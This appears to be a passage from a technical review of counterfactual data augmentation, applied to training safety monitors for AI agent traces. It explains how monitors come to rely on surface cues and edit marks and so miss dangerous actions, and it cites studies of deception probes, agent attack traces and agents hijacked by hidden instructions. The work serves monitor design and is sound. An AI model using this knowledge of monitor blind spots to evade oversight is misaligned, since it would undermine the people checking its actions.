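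Edits also seem to help more when examples are scarce. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, trained small models to imitate a larger one. They compared a set of original examples with a set of the same size in which half were edits by GPT-4o. With eight film reviews in total, the edits raised accuracy from 76.0% to 86.1% under one training method. With 512 reviews, both sets gave about 91%. By that size, the advantage had largely disappeared on five of the six datasets and remained only on a test of grammatical judgment. Much of the benefit depended on giving the small model the larger one's probabilities along with the labels. Hamman and colleagues tested only on data like the training data.

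### Edits written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used language models to write the edits, which makes it practical to produce many pairs. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first searched SNLI for two-word phrases that predicted the label, such as "Nobody is", which occurred only in contradictions. GPT-5-mini then changed the premise of examples with such phrases so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. The pipeline kept only the edits that both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted, which left 14,631 training pairs.

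The classifier was ELECTRA-Small, a pretrained model that had already been trained on all of SNLI. The table shows its accuracy on the original test data and on 468 new pairs, and how often it got both members of a pair right, all in percent.

| Further training | Original data | Edited pairs | Both members right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Pairs only | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
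| Pairs and original data, half each | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Training on pairs alone lowered performance on the original data by 5.3 points, and mixing in original examples recovered most of the loss. Román Jaimes attributes the loss to forgetting. A change in the mix of labels may also have contributed. The pipeline never wrote neutral examples, so they made up only a sixth of the pairs, compared with a third of SNLI. A monitor trained on pairs could have the same problem, because half of its training traces would be dangerous, while real traffic is mostly safe.

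The same pipeline produced the training and test pairs, and its edits targeted the same kind of phrase in both. The 17.5-point gain shows that the classifier learned to handle these edits. Román Jaimes did not test the classifier on an independent dataset.

Other studies with machine-written edits found smaller gains, and some losses. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had three open-weight models edit examples in six languages, then trained a multilingual version of BERT on them. With training data in all six languages, accuracy on inference rose by 1.2 to 2.4 points in English but fell by 1.3 to 3.8 points in Swahili. Results on a second task, sorting sentences by topic, were also mixed. Wang and colleagues blame poor edits. Some were copies of the original, and others changed a model's prediction without changing the correct label, which put wrong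 labels into the training data. In *Macro* (2026), edits from direct prompting lowered accuracy on two topic datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a model trained to write them raised accuracy on both.

### Gains on edited tests and on independent data

A stricter test uses unedited data from a different source. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tested their sentiment classifiers on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews without further training. They compared classifiers trained on 1,707 pairs with classifiers trained on 3,414 original reviews, so both training sets were the same size. Training on pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

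Some of these gains were fragile. For naive Bayes on Amazon reviews, the advantage fell from 15.7 points to 4.3 when Kaushik and colleagues later repeated the comparison on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Training on the pairs still did better in all 12 repeated comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.2 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The repeat also included four automatic methods, published between 2017 and 2020, for flipping a review's sentiment. Training on their edits worked less well than training on the same number of original reviews in 40 of 48 comparisons, so flipping the label was not enough. Later machine edits did better. In *CREST* (2023), adding machine edits equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every outside dataset, by more than human edits did. When the added edits equaled 85% of the data, accuracy on those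 datasets began to fall. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) questioned in *NeuroCounterfactuals* whether edits should be minimal. Their program rewrote reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on human minimal edits, both on similar data and on new domains.

A side-by-side comparison shows how much the two kinds of test differ. Gains are in points, except those from Khashabi and colleagues, which are percentages.

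| Comparison | Gain on edited test examples | Gain on independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, SVM: pairs against equally many originals | 33.0 | 2.4 to 5.8 |
| Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, BERT: pairs against equally many originals | 9.0 | 3.6 to 5.1 |
| Teney and colleagues, sentiment: edits added to originals | 33.4 | 2.1 to 4.6 |
| Khashabi and colleagues, RoBERTa: equal budgets, cost ratio 0.6 | 9 | 4.5 |
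| Román Jaimes, ELECTRA-Small: pairs and originals against no further training | 8.7 | not tested |

Edited tests favor training on pairs, for two reasons. First, the edits make surface cues misleading. A model that treats "horror" as a bad sign loses accuracy on edited horror reviews, but the word rarely appears in reviews of kitchen appliances. Second, except in Khashabi and colleagues' test, the training and test edits came from the same process, so a classifier could also gain by learning how those editors worked.

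A high score on edited traces would show that a monitor responds to the edited fact, but not how many more dangerous actions it would catch in ordinary use, where the gain could be much smaller. In natural language inference, even a small gain is in doubt. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that edited data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) linked the benefit of edited data to how varied the edits are.

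## Why the gains often fail to carry over to new data

Edited data has helped less on natural language inference than on film reviews. The label of a review depends only on the reviewer's opinion, whereas a verb, a number, a place or a negation can each decide the label in inference. Agent traces are more like inference, since at least four kinds of fact can make the same upload dangerous.

### Edited and ordinary data in equal amounts

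Adding edits to a training set also makes it larger, so a fair test compares sets of the same size. Huang, Liu and Bowman ran such a test on natural language inference in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited examples that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had collected. For comparison, they also trained it on five different samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on just the 1,700 originals from the edited set. They tested all the models on about 20,000 examples from MultiNLI (MNLI).

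The edited set gave no higher median accuracy than the ordinary set of the same size. It did better than the 1,700 originals, so the edits helped, but no more than the same number of new examples. One likely reason is that an edit repeats most of its original's wording. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set and 21,500 in the originals.

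Huang, Liu and Bowman also tested for particular weaknesses. One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct answer. On this test, models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on only the 1,700 originals it contained.

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the equal-size comparison with several models. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the MNLI row averages the two halves of that dataset.

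| Test | BERT, originals | BERT, with edits | RoBERTa, originals | RoBERTa, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 78.9 | 73.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| MNLI | 58.4 | 59.7 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Added negation | 41.0 | 35.4 | 52.5 | 45.8 |
| Word overlap | 50.8 | 54.7 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Spelling errors | 53.6 | 54.0 | 67.4 | 67.4 |

The differences on MNLI are about as large as the variation between training runs. Scores on the negation test varied more, by three to six points between runs, but a third model also lost ten points on that test. On sentiment, the edits raised average accuracy on four outside datasets by 0.9 points for BERT and 0.5 points for RoBERTa.

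Other comparisons disagree about whether edited data helps with natural language inference. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that BERT and RoBERTa generally did better with edited data than with the same amount of original data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He) found that edited data raised BERT's score on MNLI by 0.5 points and lowered RoBERTa's by 3.8. The average benefit on inference is probably close to zero.

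### How an edit can hide another relevant fact

Joshi and He explain these results with an example. A premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something is correct, and a worker turns it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children matters too, but "two" appears in both versions, so it doesn't help a model tell their labels apart. A model trained on such pairs can learn to rely only on verbs, and then miss the contradiction when a hypothesis mentions three children.

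They formalize this with a linear model. The label *y* is +1 or −1, equally often. Relevant features follow the label everywhere, and surface cues follow it only in the training data. In the original data, each group of features equals *y* times a fixed vector, plus random noise with variance 1:

- relevant features that workers edit = *yμₑ* + noise
- relevant features that workers leave alone = *yμᵤ* + noise
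- surface cues = *yμₛ* + noise

An edit moves the first group to where it would be under the opposite label and changes nothing else. After the edits, the unedited relevant features appear equally often with both labels, just as the surface cues do. Suppose the relevant features and the surface cues are equally strong, with total strength 1 each, and let *m* = |*μₑ*|² be the edited features' share of the relevant strength. Least-squares regression then gives these weights:

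| Training data | Edited features | Unedited relevant features | Surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | *μₑ*/3 | *μᵤ*/3 | *μₛ*/3 |
| Pairs that edit every relevant feature | *μₑ*/2 | *μᵤ*/2 | 0 |
| Pairs that edit only the first group | *μₑ*/(1 + *m*) | 0 | 0 |

Kaushik and colleagues proposed a linear model to explain how minimal pairs stop a classifier from using a film's genre. Here the same mechanism also stops the classifier from using a relevant fact.

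Whether the pairs still help depends on how much they leave out. Joshi and He measured error on data where the surface cues no longer follow the label, as the average squared difference from the predictions of the ideal weights. Training on originals gives an error of 1/6. They calculated that incomplete edits do worse than this when *m* is below about 0.77. Their proof contains a slip, however. At one step it treats the edited and unedited features as uncorrelated, although both follow the label. With that correlation included, the error is:

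error with incomplete edits = (1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*))

This equals 1/6 at *m* = 0.5. A calculation by Fan and colleagues instead compares the direction of the weights with the ideal direction, and it also implies a threshold of one half under these conditions. In this model, pairs that cover less than half of what matters are worse than no pairs.

### Training on one type of edit and testing on another

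To test whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits into six types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table shows accuracy in percent, and each column is a test set made from one type of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
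|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped most on the same type of edit and usually hurt on the others. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negations by 14 points. Phrase replacements carried over better, probably because replacing a phrase can change almost anything in a sentence.

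Some of these losses are uncertain. The negation test has only 80 examples, so a 14-point loss is about 11 answers. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples of the data, training on word replacements beat the average ordinary sample on every type of edit, but training on insertions still did worse on four of the five other types. Narrow edits clearly help most on tests of the same kind, but whether they hurt performance on other kinds depends on the edit.

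A second experiment used yes-or-no questions and replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with edited ones. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on all four other types of edit tested, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Training on negations raised accuracy on two of the other types and lowered it by about two points on the remaining two.

In the most direct test of variety, Joshi and He kept the inference training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types in it. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they added types. Adding more data of the existing kinds worked less well. Edited inference data did better than ordinary data below about 2,000 examples and worse above that. With the yes-or-no questions, adding more edited data lowered scores on an outside dataset.

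A study of deception detectors also suggests that the contrast within a pair matters a great deal. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In each training pair, the model received the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of statements 2.5%. The statements were all fairly simple, which may have kept the second figure low.

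No single pair of instructions worked for every kind of deception. On ten test datasets, the usual pair gave an average score of 0.689, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best single pair raised the average to 0.721, and using the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose those pairs by looking at the test results. Even so, the gap suggests that developers need several different pairs to catch several kinds of deception.

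### When pairs strengthened a surface cue

Pairs can also strengthen the cues they are meant to remove. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original SNLI examples. Training RoBERTa on the edited data instead of ordinary examples lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on the test with the added phrase, and from 63.3% to 55.7% on natural MNLI examples that contained a negation but were not contradictions.

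The edit can become a cue, as with the word "prohibited" in the upload example. A worker who inserts "not" to create a contradiction puts the negation in only one version, so the pair strengthens the link between "not" and the contradiction label.

The edits also strengthened a cue based on shared words. Hypotheses that took more than 90% of their words from the premise were entailed more often in the edited data than in the originals. It is unclear whether this did any harm. The test Joshi and He used was too hard to show a difference, as models trained on either kind of data scored below 10%. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, the models trained with edits did better on a different word-overlap test.

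### The arithmetic for agent traces

Suppose a developer makes pairs of traces for the upload to the partner company and changes only whether the delivery ledger has an entry authorizing it. Within each pair, the file's contents, which determine the effect of the upload, stay the same, and so does the tag that the staging software leaves on some documents.

Let the label be +1 for a dangerous trace and −1 for a safe one. Let each feature be +1 if it usually goes with danger and −1 if it usually goes with safety. A pair with a harmless file and a tag looks like this:

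| Version | Label | Effect | Tag | Label × effect | Label × tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Dangerous | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Both products average zero, and they would do so for any values of the effect and the tag that stay fixed within the pair.

Now let pairs make up a share *q* of the training data, and let *r* be a feature's correlation with the label in the unpaired rest. If +1 and −1 are equally common for the label and for the feature, the correlation is the average product:

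overall correlation = *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × *r* = (1 − *q*)*r*

If the effect and the tag each correlate with the label at *r* = 0.6 in unpaired traces, each matches the label in 80% of them. Pairing half of the data lowers both correlations to 0.3. If authorization also starts at 0.6, its correlation rises to 0.8 because it matches the label in every pair.

The pairs have made the tag less predictive of danger, as the developer wanted, but they have made the action's effect less predictive by the same amount. Pairs therefore don't distinguish a safety fact that was left unedited from a surface cue. A monitor that learned only from these correlations might allow an authorized upload of a file full of customers' names, because authorization now outweighs everything else.

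This result holds only if the effect and the tag start with the same correlation and vary equally across the pairs. If their correlations start at 0.8 and 0.4, they fall to 0.4 and 0.2, and the effect still has the higher one. The second assumption is not quite realistic, because the file has to be harmless in both versions of a valid authorization pair. The effect is then −1 in every such pair, and its overall correlation is 0.35 instead of 0.3.

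The argument also assumes that the monitor weighs each feature separately. A more flexible monitor might learn that every unpaired trace with a leak is dangerous, while some safe traces have the tag. It would then distinguish the leak from the tag even when their correlations are equal.

The most important assumption is that the monitor knows nothing before training. Chen and colleagues tested six models that had not been trained on their pairs, and all six blocked far more often when the effect became harmful. A monitor built on such a model doesn't need to learn from the training data that leaking customers' names is dangerous. Zheng and colleagues also found that a monitor trained on two sources of risk improved on six others.

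Pretraining is not a guarantee, though, because RoBERTa is also pretrained, and training on insertions still made it worse at most other edits. The comparison is imperfect, since RoBERTa had not learned to do inference before that training, whereas a current language model can already judge an upload. Training on authorization pairs could preserve or weaken that ability. A developer can find out which by testing the model on effect pairs before and after the training.

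### Training methods that try to recover the lost features

Fan and colleagues called the problem "myopia" and tried to fix it by changing the training method instead of the data. They reasoned that a classifier trained on the original data uses all the relevant features but also surface cues, while one trained on the edited data avoids those cues but misses relevant features that the edits left unchanged. In their linear analysis, a suitable average of the two classifiers is closer to the ideal than either one.

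Their method adds two penalties to the usual training loss. The first treats the originals and the edits as separate datasets and penalizes a classifier if scaling its output up or down would improve it on either dataset. The second penalizes differences between the internal vectors of the two texts in a pair, but only in the part of each vector that doesn't influence the prediction, because the unedited context should be the same in both texts.

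The method raised average accuracy on outside datasets by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The largest gain came with machine-written edits. With human edits, RoBERTa improved from 91.6% to 93.0% on sentiment and from 71.0% to 72.7% on inference. Fan and colleagues also found that, without the penalties, a model trained on edited reviews often misjudged complex sentences, such as one that called a film predictable but praised its style. They suggest that minimal edits draw the model's attention to single words and away from sentence structure. Edits to agent traces could have a similar weakness if they change only the value in a record and never the order of the steps.

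Qiu and colleagues retested the method with four models on two tasks. Compared with ordinary training on the same edited data, the method raised average accuracy on outside data in five of the eight cases and lowered it in three, once by 4.0 points.

Their own method keeps both members of a pair in the same training batch and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal vectors for texts with the same label and pushes apart those for texts with different labels. The loss separates each text from its edited partner, but also from unrelated texts with a different label, which differ from it in many ways. It can therefore lead the model to use features that the edit did not change.

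This raised average accuracy on outside data in all eight cases, by 0.8 to 3.0 points over ordinary training on the edits. Part of the gain came from the contrastive loss rather than the pairs. On the inference task, RoBERTa scored 64.7% after ordinary training on the originals. With a contrastive loss, it scored 65.9% using machine-made paraphrases and 66.8% using the pairs. These methods may be worth trying on a monitor, but they can't reveal a fact that never varies in the training data.

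### Varying the edits and adding unpaired traces

The practical rule is to make pairs for every safety fact the monitor should use, and to keep ordinary unpaired traces in the training data. The earlier arithmetic shows why variety helps. Suppose half of the data is still paired, but half of those pairs change the authorization and the other half change the effect:

| Training data | Authorization | Effect | Tag |
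|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired traces only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Half paired, authorization only | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Half paired, authorization and effect | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The pairs now separate both safety facts from the tag. Spreading the same number of pairs over four facts gives each fact a correlation of 0.425, which is still above the tag's 0.3, but by a smaller margin. A developer who covers more facts therefore needs more pairs to keep the same margin.

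Including unpaired traces in the training data helps a monitor keep using the facts that no pair changes. Joshi and He tested this idea on natural language inference by training RoBERTa on 7,000 examples, 10% of which were edits of a single type. Training on insertions no longer lowered accuracy on negations, which was 77.3% with or without the insertions. Accuracy across all edit types rose from 71.4% to between 72.9% and 73.4%, depending on the type used in training.

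But unpaired traces also bring back the surface cues. If 10% of the traces are edited copies and their originals are also in the data, pairs make up 20% of the data, and the tag's correlation with the label falls only from 0.6 to 0.48. Unpaired traces are more useful when they come from many sources, because a tag from one team's software is then less likely to predict the label.

The evidence that variety helps is moderate. The linear model predicts it, and Joshi and He confirmed it for one model and one task while holding the number of examples fixed. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy on outside data rose from 58.6% to 64.5% as they increased the number of edits per original from one to four, but the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. Training on the larger edited set beat training on 20,000 originals by 3.3 points on average, and almost all of that lead came from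 the word-overlap test.

The support for mixing is weaker. Joshi and He tried only one proportion of edits on each task, so their results don't show which proportion is best. They also used short texts and a model from 2019. *COFFEQA* (2026), a study of training small models to answer questions, notes that few researchers have fine-tuned large language models on counterfactual data. A developer should therefore compare several proportions on traces from a source not included in the training data, and score each safety fact separately.

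## Who writes the edits and what marks they leave

The variety of the edits depends largely on who writes them. A developer can hire crowd workers, ask security experts or prompt a language model, and each kind of editor has habits of wording. An editor usually writes only one of the two traces in a pair, so the traces differ in these habits as well as in the safety fact.

### Models that recognize the annotator

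In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) measured how much a model gains from such habits on MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. In OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24% of the data.

Giving BERT a code that identified the writer of each example raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, even though the code has no bearing on the correct answer. Accuracy also rose on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, but that could be chance. BERT could also identify prolific writers from their text alone. Its scores, where 1 is perfect, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five writers in CommonsenseQA and below 0.5 for the top five in MNLI, which had 380 writers.

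Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples written by groups of five annotators whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for each of the five groups was 12.4 to 23.3 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. The smallest group wrote only about 44 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise. On the other two datasets, accuracy was higher than on the random test set for some groups and lower for others.

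To test whether new annotators simply write harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific annotator's examples into the training set and kept its size constant. Accuracy on that person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the questions were not inherently hard. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has more annotators and a more even spread of work. MNLI is also far larger, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains the result.

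Experts are better placed than crowd workers to judge whether an approval covers a particular action, but there are few of them, so each writes a large share of the data. If two security engineers write all the dangerous traces and other staff write the safe ones, a monitor can learn the engineers' style. Each writer should therefore produce both safe and dangerous versions.

### How instructions narrow the edits

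Writers pick up some habits from the developer's instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the sample items in the instructions for 14 language datasets with the items workers wrote. On average, 73% of a dataset's samples shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the collected items used it too. For questions about the duration of events, all three samples used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions.

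The task itself might favor such wording, so they asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without sample items:

| Task | Measure | With samples | Without samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | Share using "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Finding what a phrase refers to | Share using "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Duration of events | Distinct patterns | 4 | 10 |
| Finding what a phrase refers to | Distinct patterns | 5 | 9 |

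The experiment is small, but the differences are large. Adding more samples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In five of the 14 datasets, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions, and these datasets had relatively many samples. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied items and showing each writer a different random selection.

If a developer illustrates the task with one example, a deleted approval, writers will probably delete many approvals and produce few that have expired or that cover another file. But if the developer gives no examples, writers may misunderstand what they are allowed to change.

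### How an edit becomes a cue

Suppose an editor receives safe traces and makes each one dangerous by changing the approval record:

| Action | Original record (safe) | Edited record (dangerous) |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the March sales file | Approved 4 April | Please note that no approval exists for this upload |
| Create a share link | Approved 9 April | Please note that no approval exists for this link |
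| Grant an administrator role | Approved until June | Please note that no approval exists for this role |

Each edit changes the intended fact, and each label is correct. But a monitor could label every pair correctly by looking for "Please note", the word "no", or a long record. It might then block an upload whose record reads "Please note that public files need no approval", and allow one whose approval expired last week.

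Editing in both directions removes part of the problem. Let *f* be the share of pairs in which the edited version is the dangerous one, and let *a* be how often a model can correctly tell whether a trace is edited. A monitor that calls every edited-looking trace dangerous then has this accuracy on the pairs:

accuracy = *fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)

A monitor that identifies the edited trace 80% of the time (*a* = 0.8) and calls it dangerous is right 80% of the time if every edit creates danger, 65% if three quarters do, and 50% if half do. An even split doesn't help with habits that appear only in edits of one kind, such as an editor who writes "Please note" only when removing an approval. One solution is to have the same editor rewrite the record in both versions, so that both carry the editor's style.

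Similar marks exist in agent data. Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined public traces from LinuxArena, where agents work in live software environments. Average command length alone separated attacks from honest work with a score of 0.910, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In a subset where people created the attacks and Claude Opus produced the honest traces, the number of actions alone scored 0.947. But command length also scored 0.943 among traces from a single model, Claude Haiku, so authorship can't be the whole explanation, and attacks may need shorter commands in these tasks.

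### Language models as editors

Early language models were poor editors. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits as training data for detecting sexism and hate speech. Among the human edits, crowd workers wrote those for sexism and experts wrote those for hate speech. The machine edits came from Polyjuice (based on GPT-2), Flan-T5 (a small model), and a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5.

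With equal amounts of training data, human edits gave the best results for hate speech on data from other sources, and ChatGPT's edits came second. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits worked best. The size of the edits differed greatly between editors. The table shows the average number of tokens changed:

| Editor | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 |
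| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 |

Small edits often failed to change the label. Flan-T5 changed a claim that men are "more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a sexist generalization. Two of the researchers labeled 600 machine edits without seeing the originals and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not flipped the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14% and 42%, so the other two models failed about 80% of the time.

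ChatGPT's longer edits can themselves mark a text as edited. ChatGPT also tended to delete words for groups of people, as the human editors did when they edited sexist posts. If the harmless version of a pair usually lacks these words, a classifier can learn to flag harmless posts that mention women.

The models in that study are several generations old, but in a newer comparison, edits by people still do better on harder tasks. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, had language models revise an edit repeatedly until a classifier changed its prediction. They then trained classifiers on originals alone, originals plus edits by people, or originals plus edits by OLMo2-7B, a small open model. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the best of six versions of the method for each test.

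| Test | No edits | Human edits | Machine edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original | 77.9 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Film reviews, edited by people | 50.1 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| Inference, original (training edits change hypotheses) | 40.9 | 58.4 | 44.1 |
| Inference, hypotheses edited by people | 33.9 | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Inference, premises edited by people | 33.4 | 50.9 | 33.0 |

Machine edits matched human edits on reviews but were far behind on inference, which agent traces resemble more. The gap may overstate the human advantage, since people also wrote the edited test examples. The machine method also stopped editing as soon as the classifier's prediction changed, even if the correct label had not. The experiment doesn't show how well a stronger model would edit. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* found a similar split. In tests on human-written edits, training with machine edits generally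 improved sorting sentences by topic but lowered accuracy on English inference.

Stronger models have a different problem, which is that they change too much. When *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked frontier models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, the edits nearly always worked but were far larger than necessary. There was also a trade-off between making an edit small and making it work. In an agent trace, a monitor could learn to rely on any of the unnecessary changes instead of on what makes the action dangerous.

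Datasets with correct labels can still carry marks. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. But BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

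Stock phrases explain much of this. For a premise about two women hiking, GPT-4 wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool," and "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in its 133,629 training examples. For each of the three models, a simple classifier could exceed 60% accuracy using just ten words. Llama also reused "Someone" and "catch" from the sample neutral hypothesis in its prompt, much as people copy the examples in their instructions. These models are old, but Zheng and colleagues warn that their own synthetic agent traces may inherit biases and errors from the model that wrote them.

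### Editors that assume the most likely context

In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) present a theorem about one way an editor's edits can be too narrow. It applies to any "context-guessing machine", their term for a human or machine editor that settles on the most likely context behind a text and ignores the others. The theorem concerns label-preserving edits, which are meant to teach a classifier to ignore an irrelevant feature.

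In their example, a classifier predicts whether a product review is helpful, and should ignore whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and the rest are sarcastic, which affects their tone:

| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

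An editor receives a positive review and has to rewrite it as if the reviewer held the opposite opinion. If liking and disliking are equally common, the chance that the reviewer likes the product is:

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The editor therefore assumes a satisfied customer wrote the review and writes a negative version. But a sarcastic critic could also have written it, in which case the opposite version would be neutral. The editor never writes the neutral version, so the edit doesn't teach the classifier to treat neutral and positive reviews alike.

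More generally, let *S* be the set of versions that any possible context could produce, and *G* the set that the most likely context could produce. A classifier that truly ignores the irrelevant feature must represent every version in *S* the same way. Training on the editor's work requires this only for *G*. Because *G* is a subset of *S*, the training requirement is never stricter and may be weaker. Mouli and colleagues complete the proof with a linear example in which it is weaker.

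Some such datasets can still succeed under the theorem. In the review example, the gap closes if the training data include neutral reviews. Only a sarcastic fan writes those, and their opposite versions are positive, so editing them links the two tones.

A language model may behave like this kind of editor because it generates text by favoring likely continuations. The theorem doesn't establish that it does, but the thousands of swimming pools suggest a tendency. A model asked to make an upload unauthorized might almost always write that no approval exists, although an approval can also expire, cover a different file or come from someone without authority. Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors all the likely contexts, or sampling from them. For agent traces, a developer could list the ways permission can fail and assign one to each edit.

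### Using real text to widen variety

In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) drew on real text rather than a list, which contains only what its author thought of. They trained a search model on human edits to find text that was related to an example but had the opposite label. Paraphrases of the example served as wrong answers during training. For film reviews, the model searched about 8 million sentences. A program then reduced the results to keywords, which GPT-3 used to edit the original. GPT-3's prompt contained four demonstrations and the instructions that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had given their workers.

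In one inference example, the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135." Without search results, GPT-3 wrote the usual negation, "My taxes are not $135." With search results that included a sentence about someone who spent over $2,000 on a computer, it wrote "My taxes are probably over $135."

To compare training data, the researchers added edits of 1,700 film reviews to a larger set of originals. The table shows accuracy in percent:

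| Edits added | Tweets | Film review sentences | Yelp reviews | Film reviews edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| By people | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| By GPT-3 alone | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| By GPT-3 with search results | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

Search results added more than two points on tweets and on film review sentences, but nothing on Yelp. Human edits gave the best results only on the test that people had also edited. Dixit and colleagues found that the search model could also help people write more varied edits. For agent traces, a developer could search real policy records and support tickets, which contain conditions and exceptions that an editor might not think of.

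### Checking for marks and wrong labels

Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. For machine edits, this means holding out everything that one generator wrote. A random split can hide a failure to generalize. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested a rule that memorized which tool names usually went with danger. It scored 0.901 out of 1 when all domains appeared in both training and test data, but 0.495 on domains left out of training.

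Holding out one language model is a weaker test than holding out a person, because different models write in similar ways. Their writing also shares some patterns with people's. Proebsting and Poliak found that a classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's data (88%) than on SNLI's own test set (72%). The test set should therefore include real traces, or at least traces from several kinds of author.

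The developer should also train one classifier to tell edited traces from originals, and another to predict the safety label from surface features alone. *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of agents that follow malicious instructions hidden in what they read, includes the second check. A simple classifier received six numbers about each trace and no information about the trace's meaning or the order of its steps. Its overall score was a modest 0.734, where 0.5 is chance, but a modest overall score doesn't rule out a strong cue in one part of the data. The classifier flagged 88% of the traces in which the attack fully succeeded, compared with 8% of those with a partial hijack and 10.5% of the benign ones.

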